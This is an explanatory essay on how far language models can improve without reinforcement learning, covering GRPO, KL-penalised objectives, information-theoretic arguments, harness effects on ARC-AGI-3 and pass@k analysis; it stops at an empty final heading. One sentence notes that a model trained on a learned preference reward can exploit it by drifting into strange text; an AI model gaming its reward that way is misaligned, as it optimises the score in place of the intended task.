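# Capability gains for language models outside reinforcement learning

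## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model, and what counts as doing without it?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in several stages of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), one of the later stages, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

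RL has received much of the credit for progress since late 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, a model whose results rose steadily as the company multiplied the compute it spent on RL. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says the field has since spent more on every stage of training while shifting the balance towards RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a known answer or a test suite supplies the score. Lambert leaves open whether RLVR draws out abilities already present from earlier stages or teaches new ones. Whether other methods could bring comparable progress depends partly on the answer, and partly on which methods count as "other" and what "comparable" means.

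### From raw text to a finished model

Most developers say little about how they make their models, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, follows six models from start to finish. The largest, with 375 billion weights, was pretrained to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it synthetic. Pretraining used most of the compute and produced a base model, which continues text and may not stop after answering a question. In one of Lambert's examples, a base model completes a sentence about the president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida.

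The team then began midtraining, keeping the same objective but switching to about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected long documents, worked reasoning, code, and step-by-step records of models using software tools. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes defining it as a phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally include such a phase, though few developers have published how they build it.

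Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, token by token. It usually precedes RL, but the K2 Team reversed the order for its flagship model. The team first trained five copies of the midtrained model with RL, each on a different kind of task (search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions). It then merged their weights into one model and ran SFT on 330 billion tokens. RL took 4.7 days and SFT took 8.6 days.

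The team tested the model between training stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model must carry out in a live computer terminal over dozens of turns. The midtrained model passed 37.8%, the merged RL model 46.1% and the released model, after SFT, 70.2%. RL was thus followed by a gain of 8 points and SFT by a gain of 24, but some of the second gain may be due to RL. The SFT data included demonstrations in the terminal interface that the benchmark uses, and the RL tasks did not use that interface. After RL, the interface rejected badly formatted commands more often than before, 3.26 times per trial against 1.49, so some of what RL added may not have shown in the score until SFT fixed the format. The demonstrations also came mainly from two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The order of the stages and the source of the demonstrations therefore both affect how much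 each stage appears to contribute.

### One step of RL on a maths problem

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the problem is to add up the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100, which total 735.

1. The current model writes eight attempts. It samples at random, so they differ.
2. A program compares the final number in each attempt with 735 and gives a score of 1 or 0. Say two attempts are right.
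3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. A right attempt gets an "advantage" of +1.73, a wrong one −0.58.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that every token of the right attempts becomes more probable in its context, and every token of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

The step then repeats with new problems and the slightly changed model. Nobody shows the model a solution. Credit is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even those in a needless detour or in two errors that happened to cancel.

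GRPO differs from its predecessor, PPO, by comparing attempts within a group. PPO trains a second network, similar in size to the language model, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average score, which requires many more samples per problem, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The DeepSeek researchers drew 64 samples per question and scored them with a trained reward model, where RLVR would use a checker. They raised their 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The K2 Team drew between 8 and 128 samples per problem.

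A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct, reaching +2.65 when it is the only correct one of eight. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time produces a mix of right and wrong attempts in 83% of groups of eight, while one that solves it 1% of the time does so in only 8%. With GRPO, a model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already sometimes solve, which is why the K2 Team removed reasoning tasks that the starting model got right at least seven times in eight.

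In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used GRPO to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on synthetic counting problems with three different rewards. Before this training, the model got 67.3% of the problems right. Accuracy was 78.7% after training that rewarded correct answers, 63.7% after training that rewarded any properly formatted answer, and 47.7% after training with random rewards. These are single runs, but information about correctness clearly mattered on this task.

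In the larger K2-Horizon runs, the improvement was more mixed. During RL on office work, the share of attempts with an invalid tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.10%, with nearly all of the drop within 30 steps. The mean task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. The reward, which also includes penalties for faulty calls, rose by about twice as much, so roughly half of its gain came from fewer faulty calls and half from better task performance.

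### Where the training leads

Many RL recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old, and β sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the exact optimum of this objective. For each whole answer,

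new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and this target. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5, the right answers get weight 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the wrong ones keep 0.8. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the right answers a probability of about 0.65. That probability would be 0.93 with a weaker penalty (β = 0.25) and only 0.40 with a stronger one (β = 1).

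Under the formula, the probability of every right answer grows by the same factor, so an elegant proof and a clumsy one keep their relative odds. An answer with base probability zero stays at zero. At β = 0.5, an answer with a probability of one in a million rises to about seven in a million. A smaller β would raise it further in theory, but a GRPO run has to sample the answer before it can reward it, and only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 attempts would contain it.

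Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues regarded this collapse as the basic flaw of RL for language models and concluded that the penalty, more than the pursuit of reward, explained why RL worked at all. Later results count against that conclusion. Both Chaudhry and the K2 Team set the penalty to zero and still got large gains, although the K2 Team gave two of its five experts a bonus for keeping their outputs varied. The difference is most likely due to the kind of reward. In 2022 the usual reward was a learned model of human preference, which a language model can exploit by drifting into strange text, and a check against a known answer is harder to exploit. Training runs also stop long before they reach any optimum.

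Their further point, that the formula describes a target and RL is only one way to reach it, has held up better. One can train the weights until the model's outputs match the target, or leave the weights alone and sample from the base model so that the answers kept follow the target distribution. The simplest way to do the latter is to discard unacceptable answers and draw again. If both procedures can produce the same distribution of answers, a boundary between RL and its alternatives has to depend on how a method works rather than on its results.

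### Where the boundary runs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a loose test for RL with three conditions: the system's outputs can be better or worse; nobody knows, even afterwards, what any particular output should ideally have been; and the system therefore has to try things out and exploit what works. GRPO meets all three, because the checker has the number 735 but no ideal page of reasoning to compare with. Pretraining fails the second, because the right next token at every position in the corpus is the one that actually follows.

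Others define RL much more broadly, so that it covers almost any attempt to do a task well. *DeepSeekMath* works this view out in detail. Its table writes SFT, GRPO and several methods between them as the same weight update, differing only in where the text comes from, what scores it, and the coefficient on each token, which is always 1 in SFT. The paper therefore treats all of them as "either direct or simplified RL techniques". The algebra is right, but under this definition there is no progress outside RL to look for, so the question of what models can gain without RL goes unanswered.

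Under a narrower definition that keeps Byrnes's idea and is easy to apply, a method is non-RL if it improves results without updating the model's weights based on scores of the model's own attempts.

| Method | Source of the text | Do scores of the model's own attempts change its weights? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | A corpus, partly synthetic | No | Non-RL |
| SFT on given answers | People or other models | No | Non-RL |
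| Distillation (matching another model's outputs) | The other model, in the usual form | No | Non-RL, even if RL made the other model |
| Altered sampling | The model itself | No, the weights stay fixed | Non-RL |
| Choosing the best of several answers | The model itself | No, the scores only select | Non-RL |
| Fine-tuning on one's own filtered successes | The model itself | Yes, but only the successes | Borderline |
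| GRPO | The model itself | Yes, successes and failures | RL |

The rows on distillation and on choosing the best of several answers need caveats. Distillation can pass on gains from another model's RL to a model that had none. The K2 Team used SFT but no RL on its 32-billion-parameter model, with data from the pipelines that produced the flagship's demonstrations, and the model passed 62.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Choosing the best of several answers requires a way to judge them. With an answer key, this method would score as well as the model's best attempt, but answer keys are rarely available outside benchmarks.

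Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the borderline case. The model writes many attempts, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model is then trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. It works by imitation, but it also meets the literal definition of RL because scores decide what the weights learn. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that both descriptions hold. SFT on positive examples is reward-weighted training in which failures get weight zero, and ordinary SFT is the special case where every example has reward 1 and comes from a fixed source independent of the model.

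Chaudhry's main experiment tested whether the pieces missing from filtered fine-tuning matter. Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO each got the same 100 problems of mixed difficulty, the same checker and 19,200 sampled attempts. Filtered fine-tuning reached 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Only 595 of the 7,961 successful attempts in the filtered set came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its improvement. Filtered fine-tuning did a little better with three rounds than with one, resampling from the updated model between rounds. The DeepSeek researchers had found the same ordering two years earlier. In their work, training on fresh samples from the current model beat training on samples from the starting model, and GRPO, which also makes failed attempts less likely, beat both. Chaudhry also mentions studies, though, in which filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples came close to GRPO. The experiment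 covers one synthetic task and one small model, so it cannot settle how wide the gap is in general, but it does justify counting filtered fine-tuning results separately from both reinforcement learning and methods that do without it.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes a stranger borderline case, an RL algorithm whose only reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer. With that reward, the optimum of the penalised objective is the power distribution, which is the base model's distribution over whole answers raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. Other researchers try to reach the same distribution by sampling alone. The case is borderline because the weights change according to scores, as in RL, but the scores involve no outside judgement of whether an answer is right.

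### What would count as comparable progress

The cleanest yardstick is accuracy from the same base model. Give two groups the same starting weights, let one use RL and the other something else, and compare. The recovery rate expresses the result as a share of RL's gain:

recovery rate = (method − base) / (RL − base)

On Chaudhry's mixed problems, filtered fine-tuning achieved (69.6 − 67.3) / (78.8 − 67.3), or 20%, of GRPO's gain over the untrained model. Comparing only final scores hides this gap, because filtered fine-tuning reached 88% of GRPO's final score but the untrained model was already at 85%. Lambert's rule of thumb that DPO, a substitute for RL on human preferences that takes less compute, achieves about 80% or more of the final performance has the same weakness, because it leaves out the model's starting score.

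The recovery rate also depends on the decoding method. Chaudhry's figures above come from greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token. With random sampling, the base model scored 42.5% and the GRPO models scored between 70.1% and 77.1%. The model that had learned only to format its answers scored 60.3%, so a reward that ignored correctness appeared to recover more than half of the gain. Under greedy decoding, the same model scored below the base. A reported recovery rate should therefore state the decoding method, and it is suspect when the base model was losing marks for formatting.

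Single attempts are not the only thing to count. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Drawing exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced a better one: draw n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts of which 2 are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. During the K2-Horizon training on office work, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was greater reliability on tasks that the model could already do sometimes, with some newly solved tasks on top. In Chaudhry's experiment pass@64 was 98.0% before GRPO and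 slightly lower after it, and there the recovery rate has no useful meaning, because RL gained nothing to recover.

Success on long tasks at the frontier is a harder standard to meet. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time; at 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a good model notices and repairs its mistakes, but the arithmetic shows why models that differ slightly on short maths questions can differ greatly over a day's work on a code base. Most controlled comparisons use small models and short questions, so they give only indirect evidence about long tasks at the frontier.

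RLVR works where a program can check the answer, so the range of tasks a method can improve matters too. Lambert names generalisation to other tasks as RLVR's main difficulty. RL added eight points on Terminal-Bench, which the K2 Team had not trained the model on, and this is some evidence of transfer. For tasks without a clean check, the team used language models as judges, and one of them supplied the reward for office work. An alternative that did no better than RL in mathematics but also worked for essays or legal advice would be valuable for its breadth alone.

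The remaining measure is the compute used per answer. RL uses a lot of compute during training but adds little afterward, except that the trained model tends to write more (the office-work attempts grew from about 27,000 to 36,000 tokens). A sampling method needs no compute in advance but uses extra compute on every answer. Lambert reports that the RL run for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion weights, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. A sampler that spent one extra GPU-minute on each answer would use as much compute after nine million answers, which is a lot for a research group but not for a popular service.

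People who expect quick progress outside RL often describe the gains as low-hanging fruit. That claim can be tested if it means a large effect for little compute or little research effort. Filtered fine-tuning on Chaudhry's task had too small an effect to qualify. It recovered only a fifth of GRPO's gain, even though its settings came from a search over 27 training runs and GRPO had no search. Midtraining improved results but took a lot of compute and research effort. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7% to 64.5% after identical SFT. That was more training than the K2-Horizon flagship's entire SFT stage. The developers also could not rely on tests of the base model that took little compute to choose the recipe, so they had to fine-tune candidates and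 measure the results.

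## Why would cheap gains remain outside reinforcement learning?

People who still expect cheap gains outside RL argue mainly that models learn very little from each unit of RL compute, and that much of what RL seems to add comes from longer answers. They also point to past gains that needed no retraining, and to how much attention RL has drawn away from other methods.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the argument about information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass/fail score answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit. The exact amount depends on p, the chance that the attempt succeeds:

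information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail score provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it provides 0.47 bits, because failure was already likely, and at 1% it provides 0.08 bits. The score arrives only after the model finishes the attempt, so 1 bit for an attempt of 10,000 tokens comes to 0.0001 bits per token.

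In pretraining, every token of the corpus provides information to the model. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for some tokens being much more common than others. A model well into pretraining can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, and Ord estimates that it then gains about 3 bits from each one. He checks this against GPT-4, assuming a trillion weights and ten trillion training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per weight, that also gives 3 bits per token, though a weight's storage space is a poor guide to how much the model has learned.

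Ord estimates the length of an attempt from two cases. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, so he takes 10,000 as typical. For long software tasks, he starts from the tests of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens per task, and Ord guesses that a million of them were output. Comparing 3 bits per token with one bit per attempt at these two lengths gives losses of 30,000-fold and 3 million-fold. His headline range is rounder and lower, from 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold. The low end would fit attempts of about 300 tokens, and the high end depends on his guess about o3.

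Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall well short of them in either kind of training. A checker that gives partial credit could provide more than one bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment has very little value.

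### Fewer bits, better aimed

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the most direct reply to Ord, centers on that last caveat. It is a blog essay that its writer calls speculative. The writer had accepted Ord's reasoning but then could not explain why RL worked so well. A few hundred to a few thousand steps can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results, and strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps. The essay's explanation is that RL's one bit is about success, while most of pretraining's many bits are noise for the task because they help the model predict wording that has no bearing on whether a proof holds or a program runs.

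The best evidence for this view comes from fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Every token then provides a signal, and the text is the same kind as in RL. By Ord's count this should easily beat RL, but according to the essay it does worse. Chaudhry's comparison of filtered fine-tuning with GRPO suggests the same.

However, the essay understates how noisy RL's single bit is. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so the useful pattern appears only after averaging over many attempts. Counting steps also understates how much computation RL uses, since ten steps of 1,000 attempts at 10,000 tokens each add up to 100 million generated tokens.

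*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how small a change to a model can be and still produce RL's gain. The researchers froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions, and trained a few new numbers that shift those weights along fixed directions. The model initially scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GRPO, an RL method, raised the score to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 numbers and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

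Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. The run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts. At one bit per attempt, the scores could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so the one-bit ceiling was far from being the limiting factor on this task.

Some of the 15-point rise in the first set-up may have come from format. In a second set-up, with other training problems and a different prompt template, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers recovered 66% of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 recovered 87%. Those gains are harder to explain by format. Morris and colleagues also warn that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Their supervised runs used given solutions instead of the model's own, so the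 comparison with reinforcement learning changes both the source of the text and the training objective.

Another reply is that Shannon information, the measure behind Ord's figures, may be the wrong unit. It measures how surprising a message is, regardless of what the receiver can do with it. GRPO's score is a single number, but it multiplies a separate gradient at every token, and each gradient depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a model sometimes checks its work and sometimes guesses. A few scores in favour of checking can change its behaviour on thousands of later problems, because it already has a representation of checking to strengthen. A measure of usable information, which counts only what a particular learner can extract, might show a much smaller gap between RL and pretraining, but this remains a conjecture until someone measures it during training.

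Ord attributes RL's success to learning a narrow task in great depth, whereas pretraining learns broadly. He therefore expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, provides a partial test. It compared reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) with similar models that lacked this training. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but improved by more than five percentage points on most of the others. These gains are broader than Ord's explanation would suggest. However, benchmarks mostly have short, checkable answers, so they favour the kind of task on which RL does best.

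Even if Ord is right about the waste, another method would not necessarily take little compute. It would need a signal that is both dense and aimed at success, and fine-tuning on successful attempts has so far provided only the density. Giving credit for correct intermediate steps might provide both, but that would be an improvement to RL. The 13-number result is more encouraging for the alternatives. If the change that RL makes is that small, another procedure might produce the same change, or sampling might imitate its effect without changing the weights. But a change that takes only 208 bits to store can still be hard to find.

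### Longer answers or better training

Ord's other argument is about what reasoning models owe to RL. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be its starting point. The method has three steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic scale. With different limits on thinking, the points fall roughly on a straight line.
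2. Add the older model to the plot. It lies a little below the line.
3. Count the vertical gap at the older model's length as the gain from RL. Count the rest of the climb, up to answers about 30 times as long, as the gain from length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
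| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Even if most of the gain comes from longer answers, the table does not show that a method that made a model think longer without RL could capture most of the benefit. The older model did not write answers 30 times as long, and the plot does not show what it would have scored if someone had made it do so. Ord argues that RL taught the model to use the extra tokens productively. If he is right, RL produced the gains in both columns, and without it most of the gains in the second might disappear along with those in the first.

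The two models may also differ in more than RL. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of its predecessor, which could mean new data or more supervised training. Ord replies that any such changes would inflate the gap at equal length, so the true RL gain there would be even smaller. But supervised training on long worked solutions could also have taught the model to use long answers, in which case the gains in the larger column would not come from RL either. Epoch AI compared the same two models and attributed the gains about equally to training and longer thinking. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, and Epoch counted the benefit of those tokens as training. Separating the causes would require training a single base model with and without RL and testing both versions at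 equal length.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the gains from additional RL compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that using 100 times more compute per answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since RL compute raised the score about half as much, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times more of it. A later chart for o3 fits this pattern, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute. Early increases in RL cost companies little because RL began as a tiny part of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

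The one-bit score does not by itself explain the shallow slope, as a commenter pointed out in *How well does RL scale*, an online discussion of the essay. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same result, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift right but stay just as steep. For the line to be shallower, the waste must grow as training proceeds. Ord agreed and suggested how that could happen. In DeepSeek's training of R1, attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or about one token per step. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope halves. That would explain part of the shortfall against pretraining, since Ord estimates RL's slope at a third of pretraining's. Limiting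 the length of attempts might therefore reduce the problem within RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the compute axis, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also varies with the algorithm. In one study of RL scaling, which used much less compute than o1, a newer recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO. The output needed to reach a given score also falls over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Epoch estimates that, in general, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

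More thinking time helps a given model only up to a plateau, and commenters on *How well does RL scale* argued that RL's main benefit is to raise that plateau. Epoch AI agrees that RL has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not do with any amount of compute per answer. Longer answers cannot substitute for RL on those tasks. Ord's figures support alternatives to RL most strongly on problems that a model already solves some of the time, where extra compute per answer can substitute for training.

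### Gains from prompts, tools and harnesses

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model and measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model without the technique would need to get the same score. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tool use on those benchmarks was more than 20.

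"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures a technique's gain by how much training compute would have to be multiplied to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveys had gains above 5. Including a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark, and asking the model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques also needed more compute per answer. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark but multiplied the compute per answer by 200.

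By the same measure, Epoch AI later estimated that the training and longer thinking of reasoning models were together worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with a range from 1 to 100. Several techniques from 2023 therefore look as large as the reasoning breakthrough on the benchmarks that suit them. However, the unit exaggerates gains on some benchmarks. If ten times more compute adds 20 points to a score, a 10-point improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3, but if it adds only 5 points, the same improvement has a gain of 100. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments, relied on results from other papers, and placed little confidence in any single estimate. The largest gain they list, more than 3,900 for following instructions, is for InstructGPT, whose training included RL.

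A bigger difficulty is that developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a line in the prompt, and RL now trains models to do it at length. The survey shows that cheap gains existed in 2023, but not whether equally large ones remain. Some more recent evidence comes from the ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles that people find easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the year's theme as the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and tries again. Some entrants built these loops around commercial models, while others got competitive results by training networks with as few as 7 million weights and no pretraining. The small networks show progress without a large RL-trained model, but only on one kind of puzzle.

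A striking example from 2026 involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. With the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls and compressed long histories, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

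Astra's gain of 37 points with no change to the weights is only weak evidence for non-RL progress, although it is the kind of large, easy gain that supporters predict. Astra had already been through extensive RL, and the second harness may help mainly by letting the model keep a train of thought that RL taught it to produce. The standard harness discards that reasoning, so it may understate what Astra can do, and part of the gain would then come from removing a handicap. ARC Prize's two scores don't include a base model run in both harnesses, which would show how much the software adds by itself.

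OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits retained reasoning and compression with tripling its scores, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol as its example. TNW reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness. If the tripling started from there, Sol reached about 23% with both settings, far below what Astra scored without them. Most of the difference between the two models must then come from how OpenAI trained them.

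### Where the effort has gone

According to the neglect argument, laboratories have put so much compute and talent into RL since late 2024 that they have left easy improvements elsewhere. No frontier laboratory appears to have published how it divides compute or staff between RL and other methods, so the argument depends on indirect signs. According to the headline of a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. When xAI launched Grok 4 two months earlier, it showed a chart in which RL compute had caught up with pretraining, but the axis had no numbers.

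Other evidence suggests that labs still put substantial effort into work outside RL. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large efforts in pretraining, RL and alignment together. The K2 Team used most of its compute for pretraining and spent more days on supervised fine-tuning than on RL. The resources used for a stage of training are also a poor measure of the search for new methods, since a few researchers with modest compute could find a better sampling technique.

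If laboratories spend far more on reinforcement learning than on the alternatives, they may have overlooked the alternatives, or they may have tried them privately, found little and moved the money to what worked. Negative results rarely get published, so outsiders cannot easily tell which happened. Newness doesn't favor the alternatives either, because reasoning training is also new. In August 2025 Epoch AI expected plenty of easy improvements in reasoning training for that reason. Neglect is a decent reason to run more experiments on alternatives, but it gives no estimate of what they would find.

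Elicit's *Against RL* goes further than most critiques by sketching a replacement. Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, published it when DeepSeek-R1 was new. It objects that models now reason carefully when they answer but still learn by a fixed rule that turns each piece of data into a weight change. It proposes that a system reason about what a result shows before changing anything. Its example is a product feature that few customers use. A good team asks whether people never wanted the feature, rules that out because a prototype tested well, and looks for a fault in the finished version. The team learns a lot from one failure, including which beliefs to keep, whereas a pass/fail score would just be a zero.

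This is an answer to Ord's problem, because the record of an attempt contains far more information than its one-bit score. Elicit does not have a working method, but it sets two conditions for one: more compute must lead to better answers, and the system must be able to find surprising solutions, as AlphaGo did with Move 37 against a Go champion. It also suggests storing knowledge somewhere more transparent than the weights, so that a system could learn while the language model inside it stays fixed. The company reports no experiments, was recruiting researchers for the project, and concedes that RL has "many wins left". Astra's notes in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness are a small version of such a memory, and there the model did much better when its hidden reasoning was preserved.

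## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning was already in the base model?

Morris and colleagues could store much of RL's effect on school mathematics in 208 bits, which suggests that the model they started from already had most of the ability. Researchers disagree about how far this goes. One view, called sharpening, is that RL makes a model more likely to write solutions it already writes occasionally. Another is that RL leads the model to solutions it would not have written in any realistic number of attempts. An alternative to RL only has to draw out existing solutions if the first view is right, but has to create new ones if the second is.

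### What a pass@k curve can show

Single-attempt accuracy rises whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Pass@k with a large k distinguishes these cases better, because a solution that appears once in a hundred attempts barely affects pass@1 but almost always counts towards pass@1000.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the base model solves 50 easy ones on 40% of attempts, 40 hard ones on 1% of attempts, and the last 10 never. Two RL runs each raise the success rate on the easy problems to 90%. Run A also raises the rate on 20 of the hard problems from 1% to 5%, but no longer solves the other 20. Run B leaves the hard problems at 1% and solves the last 10 on 10% of attempts.

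| Attempts (k) | Base model | Run A (sharpening) | Run B (new solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 69.9% | 85.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the two runs look the same. By 100 attempts, the base model has overtaken run A in the number of distinct problems solved, but it still trails run B.

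Real curves are harder to interpret, partly because a model is more likely to guess the right answer by luck when k is large. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program printing random numbers in that range would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries on 64% of problems. Lucky guesses are much less likely in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

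A small k can mislead in the other direction. Suppose RL raises the success rate on some problem from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The base model would probably have found a solution within 30,000 attempts, but pass@32 rises from 0.3% to 97%, which looks like a new ability. Since a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, it would eventually write any solution. Whether a solution was "already in" the base model therefore depends on how many attempts are practical.

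### Where base models catch up

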